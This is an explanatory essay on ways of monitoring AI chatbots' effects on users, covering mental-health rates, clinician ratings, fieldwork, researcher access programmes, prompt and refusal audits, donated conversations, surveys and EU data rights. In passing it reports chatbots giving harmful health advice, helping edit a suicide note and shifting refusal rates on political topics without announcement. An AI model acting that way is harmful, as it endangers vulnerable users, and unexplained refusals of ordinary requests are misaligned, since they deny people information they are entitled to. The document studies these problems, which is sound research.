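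OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the October rates still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These numbers are very uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably, and it accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. The rates also do not show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse, since people experience psychosis and suicidal thoughts without chatbots.

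Newer figures of this kind are hard to find. Neither OpenAI's February update nor its account of further safety work in May gives new rates. In October 2026 the company released figures on how long teenagers use ChatGPT. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day, and less than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. The low average is compatible with a small group of very heavy users, and neither figure shows how many teenagers are distressed or dependent. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish the clinician-defined rates by age.

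Experts can also widen the range of products monitored. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) describes a January 2026 workshop of more than 30 specialists for the World Health Organization. They recommended treating the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, with measures covering all generative AI products, not only those sold for mental health. They also wanted long-term outcomes tracked, including emotional dependence. Under these recommendations, even an assistant that people mostly use to write emails would need monitoring for its effects on their mental health.

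### Where the clinicians disagreed

Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 replies from OpenAI's new model, a version of GPT-5, and from older models. They found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. But the clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

Those percentages make the agreement look stronger than it was, because two people who guess at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by one minus the chance agreement. A kappa of zero means agreement no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement. If two clinicians agree about 74% of replies and each calls half of them undesirable, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa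 is 0.24 divided by 0.50, or 0.48. If each calls only a fifth of the replies undesirable, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to 0.19. OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair" but gives only the raw percentages.

The comparison between models is still informative despite the clinicians' disagreement. Random disagreement affects the ratings of both models and would tend to make the difference between them look smaller, provided the clinicians did not know which model had written each reply. But the disagreement limits what anyone can conclude from a precise-looking automated score. OpenAI's automated test rated the new model's replies to difficult mental health conversations as 92% compliant with the taxonomy, but specialists may disagree about many of the replies counted as compliant.

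The clinicians' agreement is also little help in checking the weekly rates, because the clinicians judged ChatGPT's replies, not the users' condition. Two psychiatrists might agree that a reply was kind and sensible but disagree about whether the user was manic. To check the rates, clinicians would need to read a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations and record which users showed the relevant signs. OpenAI's account gives no agreement figure for that task.

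Expert judgement is still useful to a company even if specialists disagree about a quarter of cases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2026 that the company relied on expert guidance about suicide but that experts were unsure how best to handle such crises, as Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. The uncertainty is real, but clinicians can disagree about the best reply to a suicidal person and still agree that a chatbot should not help to edit a suicide note, which the journalist Laura Reiley found that ChatGPT had done for her daughter. Disagreement is also useful for monitoring. If OpenAI published agreement rates for each type of case, outsiders could see which of its categories are well defined and which depend on who does the rating.

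Interpreting a sign also often requires judging how long earlier remarks remain relevant. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry a serious warning sign from one conversation into later ones. A request that looks ordinary in one chat may be alarming if the same person talked about suicide the day before. Psychiatrists and psychologists, including specialists in suicide prevention, advised on when the system should write a note, how much of the history was relevant, and how long the note should influence replies. Engineers cannot determine from usage data alone how long a remark about wanting to die should matter.

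In OpenAI's internal tests, the changes improved the rate of safe replies across several conversations by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The company designed those conversations to emulate high-risk situations, so the tests measured the model's behaviour, not what happened to real users.

### What observers see in person

Clinicians who read conversations still see only what a user typed. Fieldworkers go where people use a system, watch them, and ask them about what they are doing.

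Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, they visited 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses photographed patients' eyes. Previously, the nurses sent the photographs to a specialist and could wait up to ten weeks for an answer. The system could assess them almost immediately, and it had matched specialists in earlier tests.

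In the first six months, nurses submitted 1,838 images, and the system rejected 21% of them as too poor to assess. That figure could be taken from a log, but the observers saw the reasons for it. Most clinics had no dedicated room that staff could darken, so patients' pupils stayed too small for a clear photograph. Nurses were annoyed when the system rejected slightly blurred images that they could read themselves. Slow internet connections held up the queue, and at one clinic a two-hour outage halved the number of patients screened that day.

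The researchers found some effects that the system's logs would not have recorded. Patients whose images the system rejected were supposed to see a specialist at another hospital, which could mean a long journey and a day's lost pay. Some nurses thought this was an unnecessary hardship and discouraged patients from taking part. The system had no images of those patients, so an analyst looking only at its records would have had no reason to suspect that they existed. The harm also depended on the place, since the same rejection in a city hospital with an eye specialist on site would have delayed the patient by only a few minutes.

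The study has limits. Google employees carried it out, people may behave differently when watched, and 11 clinics cannot represent Thailand or other countries. It also did not measure whether anyone's eyesight improved. But the observations explained an otherwise puzzling number and suggested practical remedies, such as better lighting and letting nurses overrule the system.

Whether a small sample is likely to reveal an effect depends on how common the effect is. If a proportion *p* of users have experienced it, the chance that a random sample of *n* users includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 30 interviews, the chance is 96% for an experience shared by one user in ten, but only 3% for one shared by one in a thousand. Even then, the interviews will reveal the experience only if people recognise it and are willing to talk about it. A few weeks of fieldwork can therefore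 uncover a common problem that nobody thought to measure, but will probably miss something as rare as chatbot-related psychosis unless the researchers look for it in a psychiatric ward.

The objection about sample size has had practical consequences at OpenAI. In 2025, the company's safety researchers drew on a study with the MIT Media Lab to suggest nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that some employees doubted the study because they thought it was small and weakly designed. The suggestion lapsed for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. The critics may have been right about the study, but a reminder to take a break takes little work to add and is easy to withdraw, so it seems odd to require the same evidence for it as for a claim that chatbots damage people's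 health.

### Whose expertise counts

The nurses in Thailand were experts on their clinics, although none of them had designed the system or the study. Sociologists of science have long examined what happens when officials overlook this kind of knowledge. Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) describes the classic case, which involved sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills there. Government scientists expected restrictions on selling sheep to last about three weeks, but the restrictions lasted for years. The scientists had relied on knowledge of clay soils, but the hills were acid peat, in which caesium remains available to plants.

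The scientists also fenced sheep into plots to test a mineral that might absorb the caesium. Farmers warned that hill sheep do badly when penned in, but the scientists ignored them and later abandoned the experiment because the sheep did badly. Scientific training was still necessary, since the farmers could not have measured caesium, but a study that combined the two kinds of knowledge would have avoided the mistake.

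Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022), in *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, interviewed developers who built AI systems for fields such as health care and farming. The developers tended to treat local health workers and farm workers as data collectors, and often blamed poor data on laziness or a failure to follow instructions. Workers treated this way have little opportunity to say that the form has the wrong question on it.

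Members of affected communities can know things that professionals do not. Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) held workshops on algorithms in child welfare services with 83 people, including families under investigation and agency staff. In *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, they report that much of the unease about algorithms came from distrust of the welfare system itself. A more accurate algorithm would do little to reduce that distrust, and an agency that monitored only accuracy would not know why families remained unhappy.

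Effects on young people are particularly hard to monitor, because the adults who know them best may not know how they use chatbots. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 US middle school children and found that they used chatbots for reasons they would not share with parents or teachers, according to SmarterArticles. A company that consulted only parents and teachers would miss those reasons. The specialists at the World Health Organization workshop recommended designing mental health tools with clinicians and people who have experienced mental illness, including young people. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a council of teenagers and support for work by Boston Children's Hospital to involve teenagers, in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. But teenagers willing to join a company's council may be quite unlike those who confide in a chatbot, so the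 hospital may be better placed to reach the second group.

### Letting outside researchers use the data

Most outside experts cannot study how people use a company's chatbot unless the company lets them. In 2026 Anthropic ran a pilot in which three research groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations. The groups were Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

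The partnerships began in February. Each group proposed its questions, and Anthropic's staff helped adapt them for Anthropic Insights, the company's tool for summarising conversations. The groups then tested and revised their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the tool on about 250,000 conversations for each group from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford received results from Claude.ai, and METR received results from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. METR's sample came from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, and it spanned a new model's release so that METR could compare use before and after.

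No outside researcher saw a conversation. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing it, and redacted or removed those that described how users had got around its safeguards. This affected 1.9% of Stanford's clusters, 3.33% of Oxford's and 1.8% of METR's. The affected clusters covered between about 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study. The Oxford figure excludes a question that Anthropic withheld entirely because of how it was worded. Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed and why.

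The privacy audit by Imperial College London, which failed to identify any users, was a fairly demanding test. Anthropic asked the auditors to act as a determined outsider who could use any public source and the most capable AI models, and gave them $1,000 in Claude credits. The auditors looked for facts about organisations and small groups as well as individuals.

All this made the pilot slow. Anthropic's own researchers usually refine their questions over several weeks by trying them on real data. The outside groups could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. WildChat was an imperfect substitute. Researchers could read its conversations and check the tool's answers against them, but WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's conversations do, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on the real data.

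This is a serious limitation, particularly for contextual experts. They could decide what to ask, but they could not return to a puzzling conversation and work out what was happening in it, which is much of what an anthropologist, for example, is trained to do.

### What the outside researchers found

The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted, and they usually adapted its output before using it. The group also found that friction between people and Claude was common but often productive, because it led people to clarify what they wanted. These findings are useful for understanding how people work,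 but a conversation cannot show later outcomes, such as whether a contract drafted with Claude held up in court.

In the Oxford group's early results, warmth from Claude was associated with positive feelings in users, and refusals or disagreement were associated with users pushing back. This doesn't show that a warmer chatbot makes people happier, because cheerful people may also draw warmer replies. The patterns among states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment resembled those in a separate study of everyday web browsing. If this resemblance holds up, some of the emotional effects attributed to chatbots may be effects of spending time online.

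METR compared how long tasks took with Claude to Claude's own estimates of how long they would have taken without it. Early results suggest that newer models save more time. METR checked the estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of software developers and found a correlation. This suggests that Claude tends to rank tasks correctly by length, but it does not show that the estimated times are accurate. If every estimate were double the true time, the correlation would be perfect and the estimated speed-up would be twice the real one. A consistent error of this kind matters less when comparing one model with another.

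When Anthropic reported these results in August 2026, only the Stanford group had finished its write-up. All three studies show what the researchers added by choosing the questions. Anthropic says its partners pursued research it would not have thought to design itself.

### Control of data and money

OpenAI offers a different arrangement, and its terms show how much can depend on an agreement's wording. In June 2026, the company launched its Economic Research Exchange for outside studies of AI's economic effects (OpenAI, 2026). Its call for proposals sets out the conditions, which OpenAI describes as preliminary (OpenAI, 2026).

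| | Anthropic's pilot | OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Each group set its own | Applicants propose them, starting from OpenAI's list of priorities |
| Data | Cluster descriptions and counts | Approved product and usage data, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Conversations | Not shared | Not shared |
| Money | Anthropic paid to run the tool and for some of the trials | A $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for a research assistant or contractor |
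| Before publication | Anthropic reviews for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy | Researchers share interim findings and coordinate publication through an OpenAI review |
| Stated independence | Partners may publish findings that are inconvenient for Anthropic | Researchers keep independence in study design and analysis |

Anthropic runs its tool for its partners, whereas in the Exchange the outside researchers or their assistants analyse the data themselves. This could make it easier for them to pursue an unexpected result. But publication is less secure, because OpenAI's review covers "appropriate context" as well as accuracy, privacy and legal compliance, and that phrase is broad enough to cause disputes over embarrassing results. The call also contains no explicit promise like Anthropic's about inconvenient findings, though individual contracts may be clearer.

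The Exchange also favours expertise in economics. OpenAI lists labour economics, causal inference, public finance and related fields, and gives priority to researchers who have already published on their subject. The Exchange's questions do include caregiving, health and how households use their time. But an economist could estimate how many hours ChatGPT saves someone who looks after an elderly parent and might not think to ask how the parent feels about the arrangement.

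Both companies keep control at the beginning of the process. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, which was sensible for a first attempt but leaves open whether it would admit a determined critic. It also had the final say on what data to share. These choices could influence the evidence as much as any edit to a finished paper, because researchers cannot publish findings from data they never received. The pilot's strongest safeguard is probably that Anthropic released the exact outputs its partners received, so other researchers can reanalyse them and challenge the partners' conclusions.

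Publication rights protect a study once it has begun, but they do not oblige a company to allow the next one. Anthropic is still deciding whether it can expand its programme. Researchers who expect to need access again may also avoid publishing findings that could offend the company, even if their contract allows it. A legal right of access would address these problems more directly, and the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to give vetted researchers certain data. Giacomazzo reports that Reiley has asked OpenAI to let researchers study the conversations of users who have died. These conversations could help explain how a crisis developed, but someone would have to decide who can consent on behalf of the dead.

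Funding from other sources does not make researchers neutral either. More than 75 academics were due to attend the first conference of the AI Psychological Research Coalition in October 2026, which chose seven areas for urgent research, including dependency, relationships and child development. Several of the coalition's backers are campaigning organisations, and it describes its own literature review as an effort to connect research and advocacy, according to SmarterArticles. This is a reason to want published methods and data from the companies' critics too, not to dismiss the coalition's work.

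### Consultation without power

A company can also give experts full access, listen to them and still do what it had planned. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein ranked eight forms of public involvement by how much power they gave people. She classed both consultation and advisory seats without decision-making power as tokenism.

OpenAI's Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of eight researchers and experts, comes close to this description. In January 2026 the company briefed the council on "adult mode", a planned feature that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the members objected unanimously after OpenAI told them it intended to proceed. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would find a way to access the feature.

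The work continued. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports evidence for the second warning. At one point, OpenAI's age-estimation system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT each week, so that error rate could have given millions of them access. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. In this case, the experts had identified the risk, and a fairly simple metric showed how large it might be.

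OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) counts the advisers among those whose opposition led to the decision. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) mentions only investors and internal teams. It adds that investors had been alarmed by a scandal over sexual images made by a rival chatbot, xAI's Grok. The council may have helped to persuade the staff, or its advice may have made no difference until money was at stake. Outsiders cannot tell which, and they know about the council's vote mainly from a newspaper report.

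The council seems to have had some influence on other matters. In February, while adult mode was still in development, OpenAI credited council members and clinicians with helping on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT can notify if the user may need support. Companies can more easily accept advice to add a safeguard than advice to abandon a product. Experts inside the company can meet the same resistance. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that before an update in April 2025, OpenAI's own specialists in ChatGPT's tone thought the new version felt wrong, but the company gave more weight to favourable performance metrics.

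Experts may have more lasting influence when a company turns their judgement into a routine check. After its work with clinicians in 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for its future models. A team preparing a release then has to test for both, even if it doesn't consult a psychologist. The company still decides what result is good enough. It could give that decision more weight by publishing the experts' recommended threshold beforehand and explaining any release that misses it.

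## Outside audits and surveys of users

Anyone can ask a public chatbot questions, so outside researchers can start monitoring one without the company's permission. They can send it test prompts, pose as different kinds of users, collect conversations that users are willing to share, or survey users.

### Test prompts and simulated users

In a prompt audit, researchers send a system a fixed set of prompts and grade the replies. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, call this black-box access, because the auditor can see only the system's inputs and outputs. The main advantage is that the auditor controls the prompts, so if two models receive the same prompt and only one refuses it, the wording cannot explain the difference.

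Auditors can also vary who appears to be asking. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) summarise two examples from medicine. Si and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT with simulated patients who had diseases common in low- and middle-income countries. It suggested unnecessary or harmful medicines in 23 of 27 trials, including 16 in which its diagnosis was correct. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1.7 million answers to medical cases in which only the patient's social or demographic description changed. These changes altered the models' advice on tests and referrals.

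Researchers can do the same with a product by creating simulated accounts. They might give one account the history of a retired farmer and another that of a student, then compare the answers. These histories matter more now that chatbots remember earlier conversations, because a blank account may receive answers that few regular users would see. But the researchers invent these users and may not anticipate how real people behave. A real patient may forget to mention an important symptom, or may have mentioned it three weeks earlier while asking about something else.

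### The case for continuous monitoring

Most audits happen only once. Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that this is no longer enough for political information. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published the paper in August 2026 but takes no position on the matter. Metaxa and Engler cite a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans said they used AI to get the news at least occasionally. They want researchers to put the same questions to many chatbots every day or every week and keep the answers.

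Their case rests on four features of chatbots. Answers change, sometimes by chance and sometimes because a company has adjusted the model or its instructions without saying so. Answers also disappear, and nobody can find out later how a chatbot would have answered a question no researcher asked at the time. The same model can behave differently in different products because of the filters and other software around it. Chatbots also increasingly tailor their answers to what they have stored about each user.

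Repeated audits deal well with the first two features. They produce a dated record that shows when an answer changed, and researchers could later use it to study whether the answers affected something like turnout. Researchers cannot tell from a single audit whether a policy is new or years old. For the other two features, variety matters more than repetition, so researchers would also have to test several products and simulated accounts.

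Repeated tests can also show when a system changed without showing why. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, found through such tests that Google was showing AI Overviews, its AI-written summaries, less often for political topics. The organisation had recently joined a complaint to the German regulator about these summaries, but it could not tell whether Google was responding to the complaint or had some other reason.

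### An audit of refusals

Metaxa also helped to build AI Watchman, which already does some of what the Carnegie article proposes. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes how it tracks the subjects chatbots refuse to discuss. The researchers chose 421 topics. Most were research topics of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and 20 were subjects heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on these topics. Every two weeks, the system asks several models to repeat each article and searches the replies for phrases such as "I can't repeat".

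In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the articles and the newer GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused about 2.5% of the articles in English, but about 31% of those on the Chinese topics, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

The repeated tests also revealed changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, during heavy news coverage of ceasefire negotiations over Gaza. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles on abortion rose from zero to 20%, the same week Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication.

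These rises are smaller than the percentages suggest, because each topic has at most ten articles. The first was at most four additional refusals, and the second came from two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

Chance could produce changes this small, so Dai and colleagues ran several of the prompts another 100 times on GPT-4.1, whose abortion refusals had also risen. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control article. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that article in the regular rounds. Any single test therefore had about a one-in-four chance of recording the article as acceptable. The researchers conclude that refusals about abortion probably did increase. That seems right, but they had not run the prompts 100 times before the increase, so they had no equivalent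 baseline. The timing also does not show that OpenAI was reacting to events in Texas.

Nearly 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the article, so many of them may have had nothing to do with politics. The list of phrases used to count refusals caught every one in the first round of tests, but a model that later began to refuse in different words would appear to have become more permissive.

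Metaxa and Engler now recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. At 20 repetitions, the 3,121 articles would require 62,420 prompts per model in every round, and a round already takes about ten days. To reduce the cost, they suggest that universities and foundations share the infrastructure and that AI companies offer researchers cheaper access.

### Audits and the questions people ask

Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to recite Wikipedia. Oliver Marsh, who has audited chatbots' answers about German elections, makes a broader version of this objection in *We Need Google Trends for AI* (September 2026). He argues that an audit of answers reveals little about risks to society unless researchers also know what people ask.

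Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer 1% of the time to a question that people ask 5 million times, and 50% of the time to a question that people ask 200 times. It gives 50,000 harmful answers to the first question and 100 to the second. An auditor who knew only the failure rates would report the second question as the more serious problem.

Auditors might not notice the first problem. If they ask that question 20 times, which is within the range Metaxa and Engler recommend, they have only an 18% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. They would have to ask it about 300 times to have a 95% chance. Auditors can't do that for every conceivable question, so they need to know which ones are common.

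Marsh encountered this problem in 2024, when he and AlgorithmWatch studied chatbots during regional elections in Germany. They asked Microsoft, Google and OpenAI how often people used certain election-related terms in their prompts. Microsoft supplied some figures, which showed that such prompts rose from between 2,000 and 4,000 per state in August to more than 6,000 in September, the month of the elections. Data from a similar request for the 2025 federal election showed that many more prompts mentioned the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland than any other party. But the researchers could not see what people were asking about the party, or refine their request after seeing the first results.

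Marsh proposes a public index modelled on Google Trends, which shows how interest in a search term varies over time and between places without revealing any individual's searches. An equivalent for AI would need to be up to date and detailed enough to show trends while protecting users' privacy. Auditors could then choose prompts on subjects that people really ask about, and multiply each failure rate by an estimate of how often the question comes up. Marsh considers the usage statistics that AI companies already publish a poor substitute because they concentrate on work and let the companies control how AI use is portrayed.

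An index of this kind would be harder to build for chatbots than for a search engine. People write to chatbots in whole paragraphs and refer to earlier messages, so a count of the word "abortion" would combine requests for medical help with requests for help on a school essay. Sorting prompts by purpose would require a classifier, which would misclassify some of them. Only the companies have enough conversations to do this well, so outsiders would need a way to check the results.

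The AI Observatory is an independent public platform built by researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that it combines 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, collected with the consent of about 5,000 users. They used 52 models, so the platform allows comparisons between products that no company's own report offers. But the conversations date from 2023 to 2025 and are far too few to show what voters in one German state are asking this month.

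### Conversations donated by users

Researchers can also get real questions from the people who asked them. In data donation, users download their records from a company and give researchers a copy. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks. The participants exported their complete ChatGPT histories, and a program on their own computers removed names and email addresses before they uploaded the files. The resulting dataset contains 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026 and each participant's age and gender.

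Of these conversations, 15,555 were about health. The researchers had Google's Gemini model rate the safety of ChatGPT's replies on a scale from 1 to 7, and they counted a conversation as high-risk if any reply scored 3 or lower. The share of health conversations that were high-risk ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan.

They then repeated the ratings, this time giving Gemini a profile of what each user had revealed in earlier conversations. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations that had looked safe in isolation turned out to be unsafe for the person asking. Advice to fast, for example, may be harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an ulcer. An audit from a blank account could not have found this, nor could a company that examined each conversation separately.

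These results depend heavily on Gemini's judgement. One of the researchers read 400 of the conversations and found a specific fault in each of the 128 that Gemini had rated high-risk, but a reader who expects a fault can easily find one. Scoring each conversation by its worst reply also gives long conversations more chances to count as high-risk. The study found that the high-risk rate rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, but the newer models may have given worse advice, or people may have had longer and more serious conversations with them. The ratings also don't show whether anyone followed the advice.

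Donated histories can still reveal effects on people who never used the chatbot. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations were about a dependent, compared with 1% of men's. If ChatGPT gives a mother bad advice about her child's fever, the child bears the consequences, but no survey of users would include the child.

The greatest weakness of data donation is self-selection, since the people who choose to take part differ from those who don't. About two-thirds of the participants were men, according to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's companion paper on the same data, and all were comfortable enough with computers to do paid tasks online. Even among such people, many decline to donate. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) draws on an earlier study of experienced survey-takers in the United States, Britain and Canada, in which only 767 of 2,884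 participants finished and donated their ChatGPT history.

Researchers can make data donation more acceptable by letting people choose what to share. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes CANDOR, a system that lets participants select which platforms, types of data and periods to include. It also records these choices, so researchers can distinguish data that someone withheld from data that never existed. More people may agree to take part on these terms, but they may leave out the months when they were unhappiest, which could be the ones a psychologist most needs to see.

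### Asking users directly

Surveys can reach people who would never share their conversations, and they can ask about things that no conversation contains, such as hopes, fears and friendships. In the largest example, the AI company Anthropic asked nearly 81,000 users what they want from AI and what they fear about it. Users chose whether to answer, so the results may be skewed in ways that a large sample does not correct. The margin of error for a random sample of that size, about a third of a percentage point, therefore doesn't apply.

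In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has a million users, and 5% of them feel that it has made their lives worse. The company invites everyone to take a survey. Of the satisfied users, 8% reply, but only 4% of the dissatisfied ones do, perhaps because many of them have stopped using the app. Of the 78,000 replies, 2.6% come from people who feel worse off. The survey therefore understates the true share by about half, and inviting ten times as many people would produce the same error. For this reason, a study like Anthropic's is better at showing the range of people's hopes and fears than at measuring how common each is.

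A probability sample avoids much of this problem because the researchers decide whom to invite, and everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. The Pew Research Center usually recruits its American respondents by drawing home addresses at random. Its survey published in June 2026 found that roughly half of US adults had used chatbots and that one in four used them daily, as Marsh reports. Such a survey also includes people who don't use chatbots, whom company logs leave out. Some people will still refuse, but researchers know whom they invited and can partly correct for the refusals.

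Even a survey with a perfect sample can give wrong answers, because people misremember their use of AI or don't recognise it. Someone who asks a chatbot a dozen quick questions a day may recall only the long conversation about a job application. Someone else may not realise that AI wrote the summary at the top of a search page. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) reports that the most common 5% of work tasks account for 19% of AI use in a survey of American workers, but for 57% in data from chatbot conversations. Faulty memory could explain part of this gap, as could the difference between counting workers and counting conversations, since a few heavy users can dominate a log. Researchers could measure recall error directly by surveying people who have also donated their histories.

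People can't reliably report how a chatbot has influenced them, even if they remember the conversation well. A voter may remember asking about a candidate's tax policy but not know how she would have voted if she hadn't asked. She also can't tell whether the chatbot left something out, or whether it gave her neighbour a different answer to the same question. A patient who doesn't realise that a recommended dose is dangerous will report that the advice was helpful. Survey questions about whether AI has changed people's opinions measure what people believe has influenced them. Those beliefs are worth knowing, but they are poor evidence of actual influence.

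### Legal rights to data

As of early December 2026, researchers cannot yet use the European Union's Digital Services Act to demand data about ChatGPT, but they should soon be able to. Article 40(4) of the act lets vetted researchers request a company's internal data to study "systemic risks", which include effects on elections, minors and mental well-being. Article 40(12) gives other researchers, including those at non-profits, access to a service's publicly accessible data. This access will probably be less useful for chatbots than for social media, because most chatbot conversations are private.

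Both rights cover only services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated this way, as Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's announcement. Article 40 does not cover chatbots without a designation of their own.

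It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but most people mainly use ChatGPT for ordinary conversation, which does not necessarily involve a web search. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a researcher studying how ChatGPT selects news sources will probably have a stronger claim to data than one studying emotional dependence.

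Article 40 already applies to Google's search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is using Article 40(4) to investigate whether AI Overviews reduce the number of people who click through to news sites. In AlgorithmWatch's press release, Marsh welcomes the chance to see internal data on risks, because companies have previously asked researchers to take their word about them. But this kind of access is for approved projects and would not by itself create the public index he wants.

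Europeans also have a right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right to collect ChatGPT histories from volunteers. Because the right belongs to the user, a study that relies on it will have the same self-selection as any other data donation.

In the United States, researchers are still asking for basic legal protection. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, urged lawmakers to protect people's ability to donate their AI usage data, including by automated collection. Two years later, Metaxa and Engler called for a legal safe harbour for audits, monitoring and user studies. Some social media companies have taken legal action to discourage public-interest research. Metaxa and Engler expect that some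 AI companies may do the same, and they advise universities to be ready to defend their researchers.

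## Incident reports, complaints and case histories

Incident monitoring begins when someone who believes that an AI system has done harm tells a journalist, a doctor, a lawyer or the company. Researchers who analyse logs or run surveys have to decide beforehand what to look for, but incident monitoring can pick up harms that nobody had thought to measure. It detects them only if somebody recognises and reports them.

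### How two databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public archive run by human editors. Anyone can submit a source, such as a news article or court filing, and the editors group all the sources about one event under a single number, so forty articles about the same crash count as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted over 750 incidents, supported by more than 3,000 third-party reports. By the end of July 2026, the incident numbers had reached 1,618.

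*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets five questions for deciding what qualifies. Editors ask whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system was identifiable, whether the system helped to cause the event, whether anyone suffered harm or narrowly escaped it, and whether the evidence is adequate. To answer the causal question, they must judge from published sources whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. This question appears again on a final checklist, the "60-Second Check". According to the guide, the database records allegations and does not rule on them, so researchers who count its incidents are counting allegations. This is also why so many of its titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

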